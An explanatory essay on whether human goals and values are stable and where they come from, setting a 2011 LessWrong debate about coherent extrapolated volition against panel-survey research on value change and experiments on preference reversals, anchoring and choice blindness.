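# Are human goals stable, and do human values come from evolution or from culture and learning?

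## What is the dispute about human goals and where they come from?

Human goals are the states of affairs that people act to bring about, such as a full stomach or an end to poverty in a distant country. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers disagree about where these goals come from and how long they last. Some goals, like getting water when thirsty, seem to come almost entirely from natural selection, which shaped the human brain over millions of years. Others differ between societies, or appear only after a person has read and argued about something. People who see human desires mostly as the lasting work of evolution tend to regard them as part of what a person is, while those who see them as products of upbringing and reading find it odd to treat today's desires as a guide to human nature.

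These views clashed in a short 2011 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. That spring, the user lukeprog complained in *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* that academic philosophers rely on their intuitions without understanding the mental processes behind them. The post recommended cognitive science and training in rational thinking, which it said must be constant because it is "not easy to overcome millions of years of brain evolution".

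One reader found this one-sided because evolution had also shaped people's moral inclinations and their ability to reason, so people would want to overcome only some of what it had produced. Another reader asked where people should draw the line if they may train themselves out of hyperbolic discounting, a steep preference for rewards that come soon. Psychologists class it as a bias, yet it comes from evolution as much as the human taste for a rich and complicated life does.

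Later in the thread, the second reader wrote that unless someone can prove that human goals are stable, the claim that people do not want to overcome most of evolution's work is "not even wrong" (a physicists' insult for a claim too ill-formed to be false). What people want would then reflect their cultural and intellectual development more than human nature.

Much of the same comment reappears almost word for word in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post whose author describes it as the write-up of an earlier comment. Wikipedia's *Coherent extrapolated volition* credits the post to a user called XiXiDu and dates it to 22 November 2011, so XiXiDu very probably wrote the comment too. XiXiDu was objecting to a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Philosophers call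 such wants idealised preferences. XiXiDu argued that there is nothing fixed to idealise, because people's values change when their circumstances change enough.

### The reply as an argument

Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. To say that people want to keep most of what evolution formed in them is to make a claim about human nature, meaning the traits that people have because of the evolution of the species.
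2. Nobody has proved that human goals are stable.
3. If nobody can prove that human goals are stable, then what people want is a fact about their cultural and intellectual development more than about human nature.
4. So what people want, including any wish to keep their evolved desires, is mainly a fact about that development.
5. So the claim about keeping most of what evolution formed passes off a fact about culture as a fact about human nature, and is not even wrong.

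This point has some merit, because the person who says they want to keep most of evolution's work is an educated adult who has read about evolution and has a view on it, unlike a forager thirty thousand years ago. In the same thread, XiXiDu reasonably asked how anyone could know that such reasoning was not itself a product of culture.

The final step overreaches all the same. If the earlier steps hold, the claim about human nature is false or lacks support, and those are ordinary ways of being wrong. The more serious trouble lies in the move from unproved stability to culture. A missing proof leaves it open whether goals are stable, and so it cannot by itself settle where they came from. Even if goals do turn out to change, XiXiDu reaches the conclusion only with the help of two assumptions that the reply never states:

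- Goals that change must have come from culture.
- Nature and culture exclude each other, so that whatever culture explains about a goal, human nature does not.

Language shows that nature and culture don't exclude each other. A child learns Finnish or Tamil from the people nearby, and can do so because humans evolved a capacity for learning languages. Asking whether a child's Finnish owes more to culture or to human nature is pointless, because the child couldn't have learned it without both. The same applies to intellectual development, if the first reader was right that evolution formed the ability to reason. Someone who reasons their way to a new goal would be using an evolved capacity.

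But if everything people do with an evolved brain counts as human nature, the term excludes nothing, and "people want to keep most of it" becomes nearly empty. The first reader needs a narrower idea of which traits count, and no one in the thread offered one.

### Stability and origin are separate questions

Goals that change are not always cultural, as a few familiar cases show. In the table below, "evolved" means that a goal arises in nearly everyone without teaching, and "cultural" means that people learn its content from others. Each label marks only the larger contribution.

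| | Stable | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Evolved** | Thirst | Motives that shift with puberty or parenthood |
| **Cultural** | A lifelong food taboo | Fashion |

Puberty is an awkward case for XiXiDu's view. In every known society, rising hormone levels bring sexual interest to people who had little of it a few years earlier. New parents often find that they care more about their infant's crying than about sleep, work or friends. These are large changes in what a person wants, and evolution has a lot to do with both.

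The food taboo is a problem for the other side. A man who grew up in an observant Jewish or Muslim family may refuse pork for eighty years and feel queasy at the thought of it, although he learned the rule from his parents and his neighbours eat bacon. So if someone had met XiXiDu's demand and proved that human goals are stable, the proof would have ruled out passing fashion, but it would not have shown that the goals belong to human nature, because a learned taboo can be as stable as thirst.

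Even thirst comes and goes several times a day, and only the disposition to seek water when the body runs short is stable. XiXiDu's best example in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is a hunter-gatherer who cares about his kills and about becoming chief, but who in other circumstances might have grown up to be a vegetarian mathematician. XiXiDu concluded that there is no set of values this person "really" has. One reader made the general point in reply that even when wants depend on many circumstances, there is still a fact about what they are, though a more complicated one that has to cover all the cases.

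That may be true, but a rule general enough to produce both the hunter and the mathematician may be too general to count as a goal. How well this answer works depends on how specific the lasting part is and on the kind of want in question.

### Preferences, goals and values

A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, such as tea over coffee, that a person states in words or shows in a choice. A *goal* is a state of affairs that a person acts to bring about, such as owning a house. A *value* is an abstract, lasting goal that guides many choices. For example, someone who values security may save for a pension, check the locks at night and turn down a job at a shaky start-up.

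Preferences can flip while everything beneath them stays put. Hyperbolic discounting shows how. On the usual formula, a reward of size A that arrives after a delay of D days is worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

to a person now, where k measures impatience. Take k = 0.2. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth about 92, so the person takes the $100. Push both rewards back by thirty days and the values become about 14.3 and 15.3, so the same person now prefers to wait for the $110. The formula and the value of k are the same in both cases. An observer who saw only the choices could report an unstable preference, and an observer who knew the formula could report a perfectly stable disposition.

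A person wants a *terminal goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it serves another goal. A participant in the 2011 thread gave an example of each. Someone sets out to finish a television series because they think it will make them happy, but finds all the sitting around depressing. They sensibly give up, because finishing the series was only a means to happiness. Someone else wants to end poverty in an imaginary country called Obscureistan and learns that success would not make them any happier. That person has no reason to stop, because they weren't pursuing the goal for their own happiness.

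Instrumental goals should change when the world does. In *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, XiXiDu observed that a supermarket changes the value of hunting. That is true, but someone who hunted to eat and now shops to eat still has the same underlying goal. A reader applied this objection to the whole post, arguing that a mathematician who studies abstract patterns on a grid probably does so because the puzzle is interesting or because publishing brings status, so the mathematician's basic priorities need not differ from those of a hunter feeding a tribe. XiXiDu made the stronger claim that learning changes terminal goals too, but the supermarket example is not evidence for that.

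One participant in the thread suspected that people have no terminal goals, only instrumental ones, some of which last because they support each other. A person might want money in order to stay healthy, health in order to work, and work in order to earn money, without wanting any of them for its own sake. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether people's ultimate goals are stable, and it is better to ask which clusters of goals hold together and for how long.

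### Schwartz's ten values

Researchers who measure stability mostly study values, and much of their evidence uses a model that the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out in 1992. Schwartz treats values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. He started from three things every human group has to deal with: individuals' biological needs, the need to coordinate with other people, and the group's survival and welfare. From these he derived ten basic values, which fall into four broader groups.

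| Value | What a person who holds it aims at | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
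| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close by | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The order of the rows matters because Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, which closes with universalism next to self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one slice, with tradition on the outside. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, so people who prize achievement tend to prize power as well. Values on opposite sides conflict, since it is hard to seek novelty and uphold custom in the same decision. Researchers can test this arrangement. If a behaviour correlates most strongly with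 one value, its correlations with the others should fall step by step around the circle, reach their lowest point near the opposite side, and then rise again.

Schwartz's original questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists several dozen items such as "social order" and asks respondents to rate how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Many people find that abstract, so Schwartz and his colleagues later wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire. It describes a series of people in a sentence or two each, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. The European Social Survey, which interviews people across Europe every two years, uses a version with 21 portraits.

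Some respondents rate everything highly. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating across all items from their score for each value, so someone who averages 4.5 overall and gives security 5.0 ends up with +0.5 for security. The corrected scores therefore show how much each value matters to a person relative to their other values. If someone came to care more about all ten values by the same amount, their corrected scores would not change.

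People may score high on security in Schwartz's questionnaire because of evolution, their parents or a recent burglary, and the score does not show which. The questionnaire's abstract wording also affects what counts as a change. XiXiDu's hunter, who hopes to become chief, and the mathematician, who hopes to publish a proof, might well get the same score for achievement. A researcher using the questionnaire would then find stability in the case that XiXiDu offered as proof of change.

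## How stable are people's values over a lifetime?

Researchers study the stability of values by asking the same people the same questions years apart, in a panel survey. They measure stability in three ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same group.

*Rank-order stability* is how far people keep their positions relative to one another on a value. Researchers measure it with a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps their place and 0 if earlier positions don't help predict later ones. *Mean-level change* is a rise or fall in the average importance a group gives to a value. *Profile stability* is how far one person's ordering of values stays the same. It is also a correlation, but across one person's values instead of across people.

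The table shows how these can differ. Four imaginary people each rate the importance of security today and again in twenty years, and the table gives two possible sets of later ratings.

| | Security today | If everyone rises together | If the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| David | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Group average | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Rank-order correlation with today | | 1 | −1 |

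If everyone's security score rises by one point, the average rises by a point and the rank order stays the same. The average doesn't change if the order reverses, even though Ana and David swap places. Whether Ana's profile changes depends on how she rates her other values. If she rates benevolence 6 and achievement 4 throughout, a rise in her security score from 2 to 3, as in the first case, leaves security the least important of the three and her profile unchanged. A rise to 5, as in the second, puts security above achievement.

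XiXiDu demands proof that human goals are stable but doesn't specify which of these kinds of stability would count. Profile stability is closest to the question of whether one person has lasting priorities. The averages matter more for predicting what people in general will want in thirty years.

### Twelve years in the Netherlands

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. They answered the same questions in seven surveys. The panel used an older questionnaire than Schwartz's, so the researchers sorted its items into nine of his ten values, leaving out tradition.

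The rank-order correlations averaged .53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and .44 between the first survey and the last, twelve years later. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .44 means that about 65 of every 100 people who started in the upper half on a value were still there at the end, compared with 50 by chance.

Individual profiles were somewhat more stable, with an average correlation of .61, but people varied widely. Half the participants had correlations above .70, a quarter had correlations below .47, and at least one person's profile had almost reversed (−.97).

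| Generation | Born | People | Average profile stability | Average rank-order stability over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent generation | 1925–1945 | 285 | .62 | .40 |
| Baby boomers | 1946–1964 | 865 | .64 | .47 |
| Generation X | 1965–1979 | 343 | .56 | .43 |
| Millennials | 1980–1992 | 106 | .48 | .34 |

The Millennials changed most on both measures. They were 21 on average in 2008, so this probably reflects their youth more than their generation. Their averages also changed, with benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security becoming more important to them and stimulation and power less important. The changes were smaller among older people, and achievement, conformity and hedonism did not shift in any generation.

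These figures may slightly overstate stability. Leijen and colleagues included only people who completed all seven surveys, which was 24% of those who answered in 2008. They were almost four years older on average than the original group, and people who keep answering a survey for twelve years may lead steadier lives than those who drop out. The Millennial results also come from only 106 people.

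Profile stability also partly reflects an order of priorities that nearly everyone shares. Most people put benevolence near the top and stimulation near the bottom, so even two strangers' profiles will resemble each other. In *Stability and change of basic personal values* (2025), which tracked adolescents for three years, the average profile stability was .66 overall but .45 for the part of the profile distinctive to each adolescent. The Dutch average of .61 would presumably also fall if the shared part were removed.

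### How much of the change is noise?

A correlation of .44 looks low for something that is supposed to guide a person's life, partly because people misread questions, tick the wrong box or answer in a bad mood. This lowers the correlation even if their values haven't changed.

The standard correction starts from a simple relation:

observed correlation = reliability × true stability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences rather than noise, and the formula assumes that it is the same in both surveys. If nobody's values changed between 2008 and 2009, true stability over that year would be 1, and the observed correlation of .532 would equal the reliability. The twelve-year correlation was .441, so true stability over twelve years would be .441 / .532, or about .83. At that level, about 81 of every 100 people in the upper half would still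 be there after twelve years.

That is an upper estimate, because some people's values surely changed in the first year. The calculation treats this change as measurement error, so it underestimates the questionnaire's reliability. Dividing by that underestimate makes the result too large. For example, if true stability over the first year was .95 instead of 1, the twelve-year figure drops to about .79.

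Reliability can also be estimated from how well the items in a scale agree with one another in a single sitting, measured by Cronbach's alpha. Alpha averages about .69 for the seven Dutch values measured with more than one item. Dividing the twelve-year correlations for those values by this average gives a true stability of roughly .64. This estimate is also rough. True stability could be higher, because alpha misses the error from a mood that affects every answer on one day, or lower, because alpha can understate the reliability of a scale with varied items.

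Even so, noise or passing moods, rather than lasting change, must account for much of the shortfall. If lasting change had lowered the correlation to .53 in a single year and continued at that pace, the correlation would have been about .15 after three years and practically zero after twelve. But the correlations across three-year gaps averaged .525, almost the same as across one year.

Estimates of stability also depend on the questionnaire. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire to 270 people aged 20 to 28 on three occasions, four years apart. The rank-order correlations averaged .69 over the first four years and .77 over the next four. These are higher than the one-year correlations for Dutch adults of all ages, probably because the Dutch scales are noisier rather than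 because people in their twenties have steadier values. Leijen and colleagues measured stimulation with only one item ("an exciting life") and power with only one ("social recognition"). Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, later rebuilt the scales and got usable measures of eight of Schwartz's values, but four of those still rest on one or two items.

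The young adults' averages changed despite the high correlations. Conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important on average, and achievement became less important. This pattern is close to the first future of the four imaginary people.

### Do values settle after thirty?

Many theorists have held that values form in youth and then become fixed. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two German panel studies that followed people from their twenties into their forties.

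The smaller panel began in 1985 as a study of young people living under the threat of nuclear war. Its members were mostly highly educated supporters of the peace movement, and 242 of them rated ten values every three and a half years from 1999 to 2017. The importance they gave to conservation rose steadily between the ages of about 28 and 46, from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. Openness to change fell from 4.76 to 4.58 over the first ten years and then returned to 4.76. Comparing only the first and last ratings would have shown no change in openness, while a three-year study during the decline would have suggested that people grow less open with age.

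The larger panel is a representative survey of the German population. The researchers used answers from 7,833 people between 1990 and 2016, although most took part for only some of that time. Self-transcendence and conservation rose with age, while self-enhancement and openness to change fell, and most of the change happened between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties. Correlations between surveys were often around .5 when participants were in their twenties, and ranged from .56 to .72 across the four groups of values by the time they were in their forties.

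Schwartz's conservation values are about safety, obedience and custom, but the German survey measured them by asking how important it was to have children and a happy partnership. Unsurprisingly, these matter more to people of 35 than to people of 21. The rise in conservation is therefore good evidence that wants change with the stage of life, but weaker evidence that people become more attached to order and tradition.

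Smallenbroek and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between people and how much from the same person answering differently at different times. In the representative survey, each accounted for about half. Among the peace activists, differences in the same person's answers over time accounted for a little over 40%. The researchers took these results as support for their view that values keep developing throughout adulthood.

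But variation within a person includes passing moods and misread questions as well as lasting changes. Steady trends, which are better evidence of development, explained only about 3% to 6% of the variation among the activists. In the general population they explained about 5%, or 10% for conservation. So adults' values do change, but most of the change in their scores between surveys is not a lasting shift.

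Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) found nearly the same pattern in a later study of the Dutch panel, *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which covered 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019. They kept people who had answered only once or twice, so their results depend less on those who kept responding. Again, about half the variation was within people, and individual trends explained about 1% to 2% of the total. The average person's rating of universalism, relative to their other values, rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or about 0.23 over eleven years, which is a modest change.

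In the two Dutch studies, Leijen and colleagues attribute the differences between older and younger people's values mainly to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute them mostly to age. If a woman of 70 has always cared about universalism because of when she grew up, her values have been stable, but if she came to care about it at 50, they have changed. No statistical method can fully separate the effects of age, generation and historical events, because a person's age is always the current year minus their year of birth. Two researchers can therefore fit the same data with different mixtures of the three. Both studies found, however, that people born later value hedonism more.

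Broad value categories can also hide changes in the narrower values they contain. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes a survey by Andrés Gvirtz and colleagues of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75. Within conformity, older people placed more importance on respect but less on behaving properly. Within benevolence, they cared more about being attuned to others' needs but less about actively helping. These opposite trends cancelled out in the broader scores. Gvirtz's team surveyed each person only once, so the differences may reflect generation rather than age. Still, people's conformity scores could stay the same in a panel study while the narrower values within conformity changed.

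### Settled dispositions or active updating?

When someone gives a new answer in a panel survey of values, that answer alone doesn't show whether they have changed their mind or will go back to the old answer next time. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) tests this by comparing two simple models of how a person arrives at an answer.

In the *active updating* model, people start from their last answer and adjust it in the light of whatever has happened since:

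yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Here yₜ is the answer at time t and vₜ is the adjustment. Each adjustment becomes part of the starting point for the next answer, so changes last. In the *settled dispositions* model, a person has a lasting tendency U to answer in a certain way, and anything that pushes them away from it soon wears off:

yₜ = U + vₜ

Researchers need at least three surveys of the same people to tell the models apart. A woman might choose 2 on a five-point scale in 2008 and 4 in 2010. If she is updating, 4 is her new position and the best forecast for 2012. If her disposition is settled, both answers are equally good evidence of it, and the best forecast is their average, 3.

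Kiley and Vaisey combined the two forecasts in one equation:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

The left side is the expected third answer, and α is a constant. β measures how well the earlier answers together predict the third, and it would be 0 if people answered at random. The test depends on φ, the share of the predictive weight that falls on the second answer rather than the first. If dispositions are settled, both answers should carry equal weight, so φ should be 0.5. If everyone were updating and the questions were free of noise, only the second answer would matter, and φ would be 1. For the woman above, with α at 0 and β at 1, a φ of 0.6 gives a forecast of 3.2.

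They applied the equation to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using panels of people interviewed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. The items covered opinions on issues such as abortion, race and free speech, and habits such as going to church. Most values of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 items, about 40%, the version with φ fixed at 0.5 was preferable, so there was no evidence of updating for those items.

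One of their examples shows how little lasting change this can mean. The survey asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant from rape. Of 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If those changes were only temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only sign of lasting change, and this item had a higher φ than three quarters of the others.

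However, answers to all six questions about gay rights showed updating, at a time when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ of all, but only because the presidency passed from Bush to Obama between two of the surveys, so people were judging a different government. Age mattered less consistently than the Dutch results might suggest. Of the 108 items with some updating, 22 showed a reliable age difference. Younger people updated more on most of these, but older people updated more on eight.

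The test has blind spots, which Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. Noise pulls φ towards 0.5, because when the latest answer is unreliable, the one before it helps predict the next. The test may therefore miss some real updating. It also can't detect a shift that everyone shares through φ. If all four imaginary people moved up a point on security, the whole change would show up in α. Finally, answers can fit the settled model without reflecting a settled opinion. Someone who has no opinion and guesses each time fits it too, because their answers show no lasting change.

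Vaisey and Kiley (2021) followed up with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. Their first test measured only how well the earlier answers predicted the third, whereas the new one compared each model with the whole pattern of answers. They also analysed the three panels separately, which produced 536 data sets from the 183 items. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive.

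Only three items favoured updating in all three panels: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun item is a useful check on the method, since a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it. Sixty-nine items favoured settled dispositions in all three panels, and 58 favoured different models in different panels. Vaisey and Kiley thought that some of these switches reflected real events and that others came from lasting changes too rare for a sample of this size to pick up reliably. The method couldn't show how many people were updating. They concluded that most of these attitudes settle before adulthood, which would mean that much social change happens as younger generations replace older ones.

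### Change over longer stretches of life

Four years is a short time in which to observe change in adults, because only a few of them will marry, have children, lose a job or retire between one survey and the next. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) therefore used six long-running panels from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes and values. The results strongly supported the idea that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, partly depending on what has happened to them before. However, these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated a lot from year to year.

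Life events seem to affect people's values more than age does. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009), a paper on four longitudinal studies, linked bigger life changes to bigger changes in values. Once the researchers took those life changes into account, age made little difference. When one value became more important to a person, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tended to rise slightly and opposing values to fall. There is no obvious reason why random error would produce this pattern, which suggests that at least some of the change in people's scores is real.

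Lersch's findings and Kiley and Vaisey's could both be right, because small changes can add up. Suppose that 1% of people permanently change their view on a question every two years, and that everyone is equally likely to change each time. These changes would barely show in a four-year panel, but after forty years about 18% of people would have changed their view at least once. The 1% rate is hypothetical, though it is in line with Kiley and Vaisey's finding that for most items less than 1% of people make a lasting change in two years. Real changes are also likely to cluster around events such as becoming a parent, which a short panel will mostly miss.

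The disagreement is partly about what to measure. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023), including Vaisey, argued that earlier studies had concentrated on whether people change rather than how much. They proposed measuring what share of the variation in a panel, excluding noise, comes from change within people. Across 610 items from seven surveys in five countries, such change was common but accounted for only a small share of the variation. This fits Lersch's results fairly well, though the two sides emphasize different parts of them.

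This evidence is mixed for XiXiDu's argument. Adults' values and attitudes are too stable to support the claim that people simply want whatever their present circumstances suggest, but they change too much to assume that a person will have the same priorities at 60 as at 20. None of these panels follows anyone through a change as drastic as the one from hunter-gatherer to mathematician, so they can't show which values would survive it.

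### The end of history illusion

*The End of History Illusion* (2013), by the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, suggests that people underestimate how much they will change, which makes their predictions a poor substitute for a longer panel study. The psychologists asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some participants reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. For example, 30-year-olds expected to change less than 40-year-olds said they had. The psychologists concluded that people believe they have finally become who they will always be.

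One problem with the method is that people can predict the same rating for the future even when they expect their values to change. Suppose a man rates security 4 and is sure that in ten years he will rate it either 3 or 5, with equal chances. His best prediction of his future rating is 4. A researcher who compares the two ratings will record that he expects no change, although he is certain that he will change by a full point. Asking people directly how much they expect to change avoids this problem, but then the result depends on whether they understand the scale in the same way when they look forward and when they look back.

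Critics also question the reliance on memory. People may remember more change than they predict because they underestimate how much they will change, or because they exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues checked the size of the remembered changes against an American panel that had measured the same people twice, but only for personality traits, not values.

The panel evidence makes the second explanation hard to dismiss for many attitudes. If fewer than one person in a hundred makes a lasting change in their answer to a typical question over two years, someone who expects to hold the same view in ten years will usually be right.

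## Do stated preferences report something already there?

People could give the same answer to a survey question for ten years for several reasons. Suppose a survey asks a man how important equality is to him, and he circles 6 out of 7. He may have a *lasting disposition*, a dislike of unequal shares that also affects how he votes and splits a restaurant bill. He may have made a *judgement on the spot* because he remembered a news report about bosses' pay. Or he may be repeating a *socially learned idea of the right answer*, because everyone he grew up with approved of equality and he never had a reason to question it.

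These can mix. A learned answer can also be as steady as a disposition. A man who circles 6 on a survey because decent people do will circle 6 again in ten years if decent people still do. Many psychologists think people also often make these judgements on the spot. In their view, such preferences are *constructed*, meaning that a person has no ranking of the options until someone asks for one, and the way of asking affects the ranking they give.

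### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Much of the case for construction goes back to Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, who showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets like this one:

| | If the player wins | If the player loses | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
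| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The expected value is the average result over many plays. For the long shot it is 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2, or $3.94. The two bets have almost the same expected value, so a person could sensibly prefer either. The students first chose the bet they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who prefers the safe bet ought to ask more for it than for the long shot.

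The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of the 173 asked a higher price for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Across all pairs, 42.5% of responses were reversals of this kind, and 3.1% were the opposite, where students chose the long shot but asked a higher price for the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could explain this, but the version of that explanation that best fit their data predicted equal numbers of both kinds of reversal.

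They argued instead that people use different methods for the two tasks. To name a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough, so a $16 prize pulls the price up. To choose, they compare the bets side by side and give more weight to the chance of winning. A second experiment with 49 pairs supported this. People priced the long shot higher when its prize was larger, but the size of the prize had no bearing on their choices. A larger possible loss affected choices but not prices.

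In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money. They chose between the bets and priced them three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and 11 still reversed at least some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic also kept a transcript of an interview with one participant, who had chosen a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 all three times. Yet he priced the safe bet at 400 every time and the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. Someone could exploit this by selling him the long shot for 550, letting him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buying that back for 400, which would leave him 150 points poorer without having played either bet.

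The researchers interviewed 11 students, and six changed their answers after a little persuasion. The researchers then described the trick, known as a money pump, to the other five. Three of them changed their answers, and two insisted that theirs were right. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same effect among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

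A researcher who only asked the man in the transcript to choose between the bets would have recorded a stable preference for the safe bet, while one who only asked him for prices would have recorded a stable preference for the long shot. This is a concern for anyone who relies on panel surveys, because asking the same question in the same way may prompt the same method of answering. A steady answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the person has a single ranking of the options.

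### A price from a social security number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported that an irrelevant number could change what people would pay for ordinary goods. The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay for it, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products based on their answers.

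Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, because people's later estimates stay near the first number they consider. The students still agreed about which goods were better, with more than 95% pricing the keyboard above a trackball and a highly rated wine above a lesser one.

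In another of the experiments, ninety students heard an unpleasant noise and considered whether they would listen again for a sum taken from their social security number. They then named their price for hearing it for up to ten minutes. Students with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and those with low ones asked for $3.55. But when the students ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the numbers made no difference. The students seem to have known how much they disliked the noise, but not how much money to ask for listening to it.

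This is fairly encouraging for research on values, because relative judgements held up best here, and corrected scores on Schwartz's questionnaire are also relative.

Later researchers found weaker anchoring effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis used the same procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis pooled 53 studies in *Anchoring in Economics* and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early ones. Anchors that were not random had more influence, which makes sense if people treat a suggested price as a clue to what something costs, and so do not respond to it arbitrarily.

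Some of the failures to replicate are disputed. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that one team reported a failure although its results were entirely consistent with the original. Still, the pooled result makes it unwise to treat the threefold difference in keyboard prices as typical.

### Can people discover their preferences through practice?

In 1979, Charles Plott and David Grether repeated the betting experiment under conditions meant to satisfy other economists, and the reversals persisted. Plott later proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that people have consistent preferences but have to find out what they are through practice, real stakes and feedback. On this view, first answers to an unfamiliar question are rough guesses, and experiments on beginners mostly record those guesses.

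The hypothesis can be tested on people who start from different anchors. If they are discovering preferences they already have, their answers should converge with practice. But if they are building on the first number they heard, each person's answers could become consistent without converging with other people's.

Ariely and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 132 people priced an unpleasant noise nine times, after considering a payment of 10 cents, 50 cents or none. Those who started from 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, against about 40 for those who started from 10, and the gap did not close. In the second, 53 students bid against each other in small groups for the chance to earn money by listening. Bids within each group moved closer together, but the groups remained far apart, and the price each group converged on depended on an arbitrary starting amount.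 For a minute of noise, students who had started from 10 cents asked for an average of 67 cents, and those who had started from a dollar asked for $2.11.

A defender of Plott can reply that nine trials in under half an hour give people far less practice than a lifetime of shopping, and that nobody regularly names a price for hearing a scream. The casino patrons are a harder case, since they had presumably gambled before, but gamblers rarely have to price a bet for someone who will exploit their mistakes. The nine students who changed their answers in the interviews may have discovered what they wanted, which would support Plott, or they may only have given in to an insistent experimenter.

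If any failure to converge can be put down to too little practice, no experiment could count against Plott's hypothesis. The hypothesis is most plausible for things people buy and use often, like coffee, where a bad choice soon becomes obvious. It is less helpful for values, because people don't get to choose between a career and a large family several hundred times, with prompt feedback each time.

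### Defending an answer one did not give

In a *choice blindness* experiment, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the option they rejected. The Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall developed the method with a card trick. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment, in which participants chose the more attractive of two female faces and then explained their choice while holding the picture. In three of 15 trials, they were holding the picture of the face they had rejected. They failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

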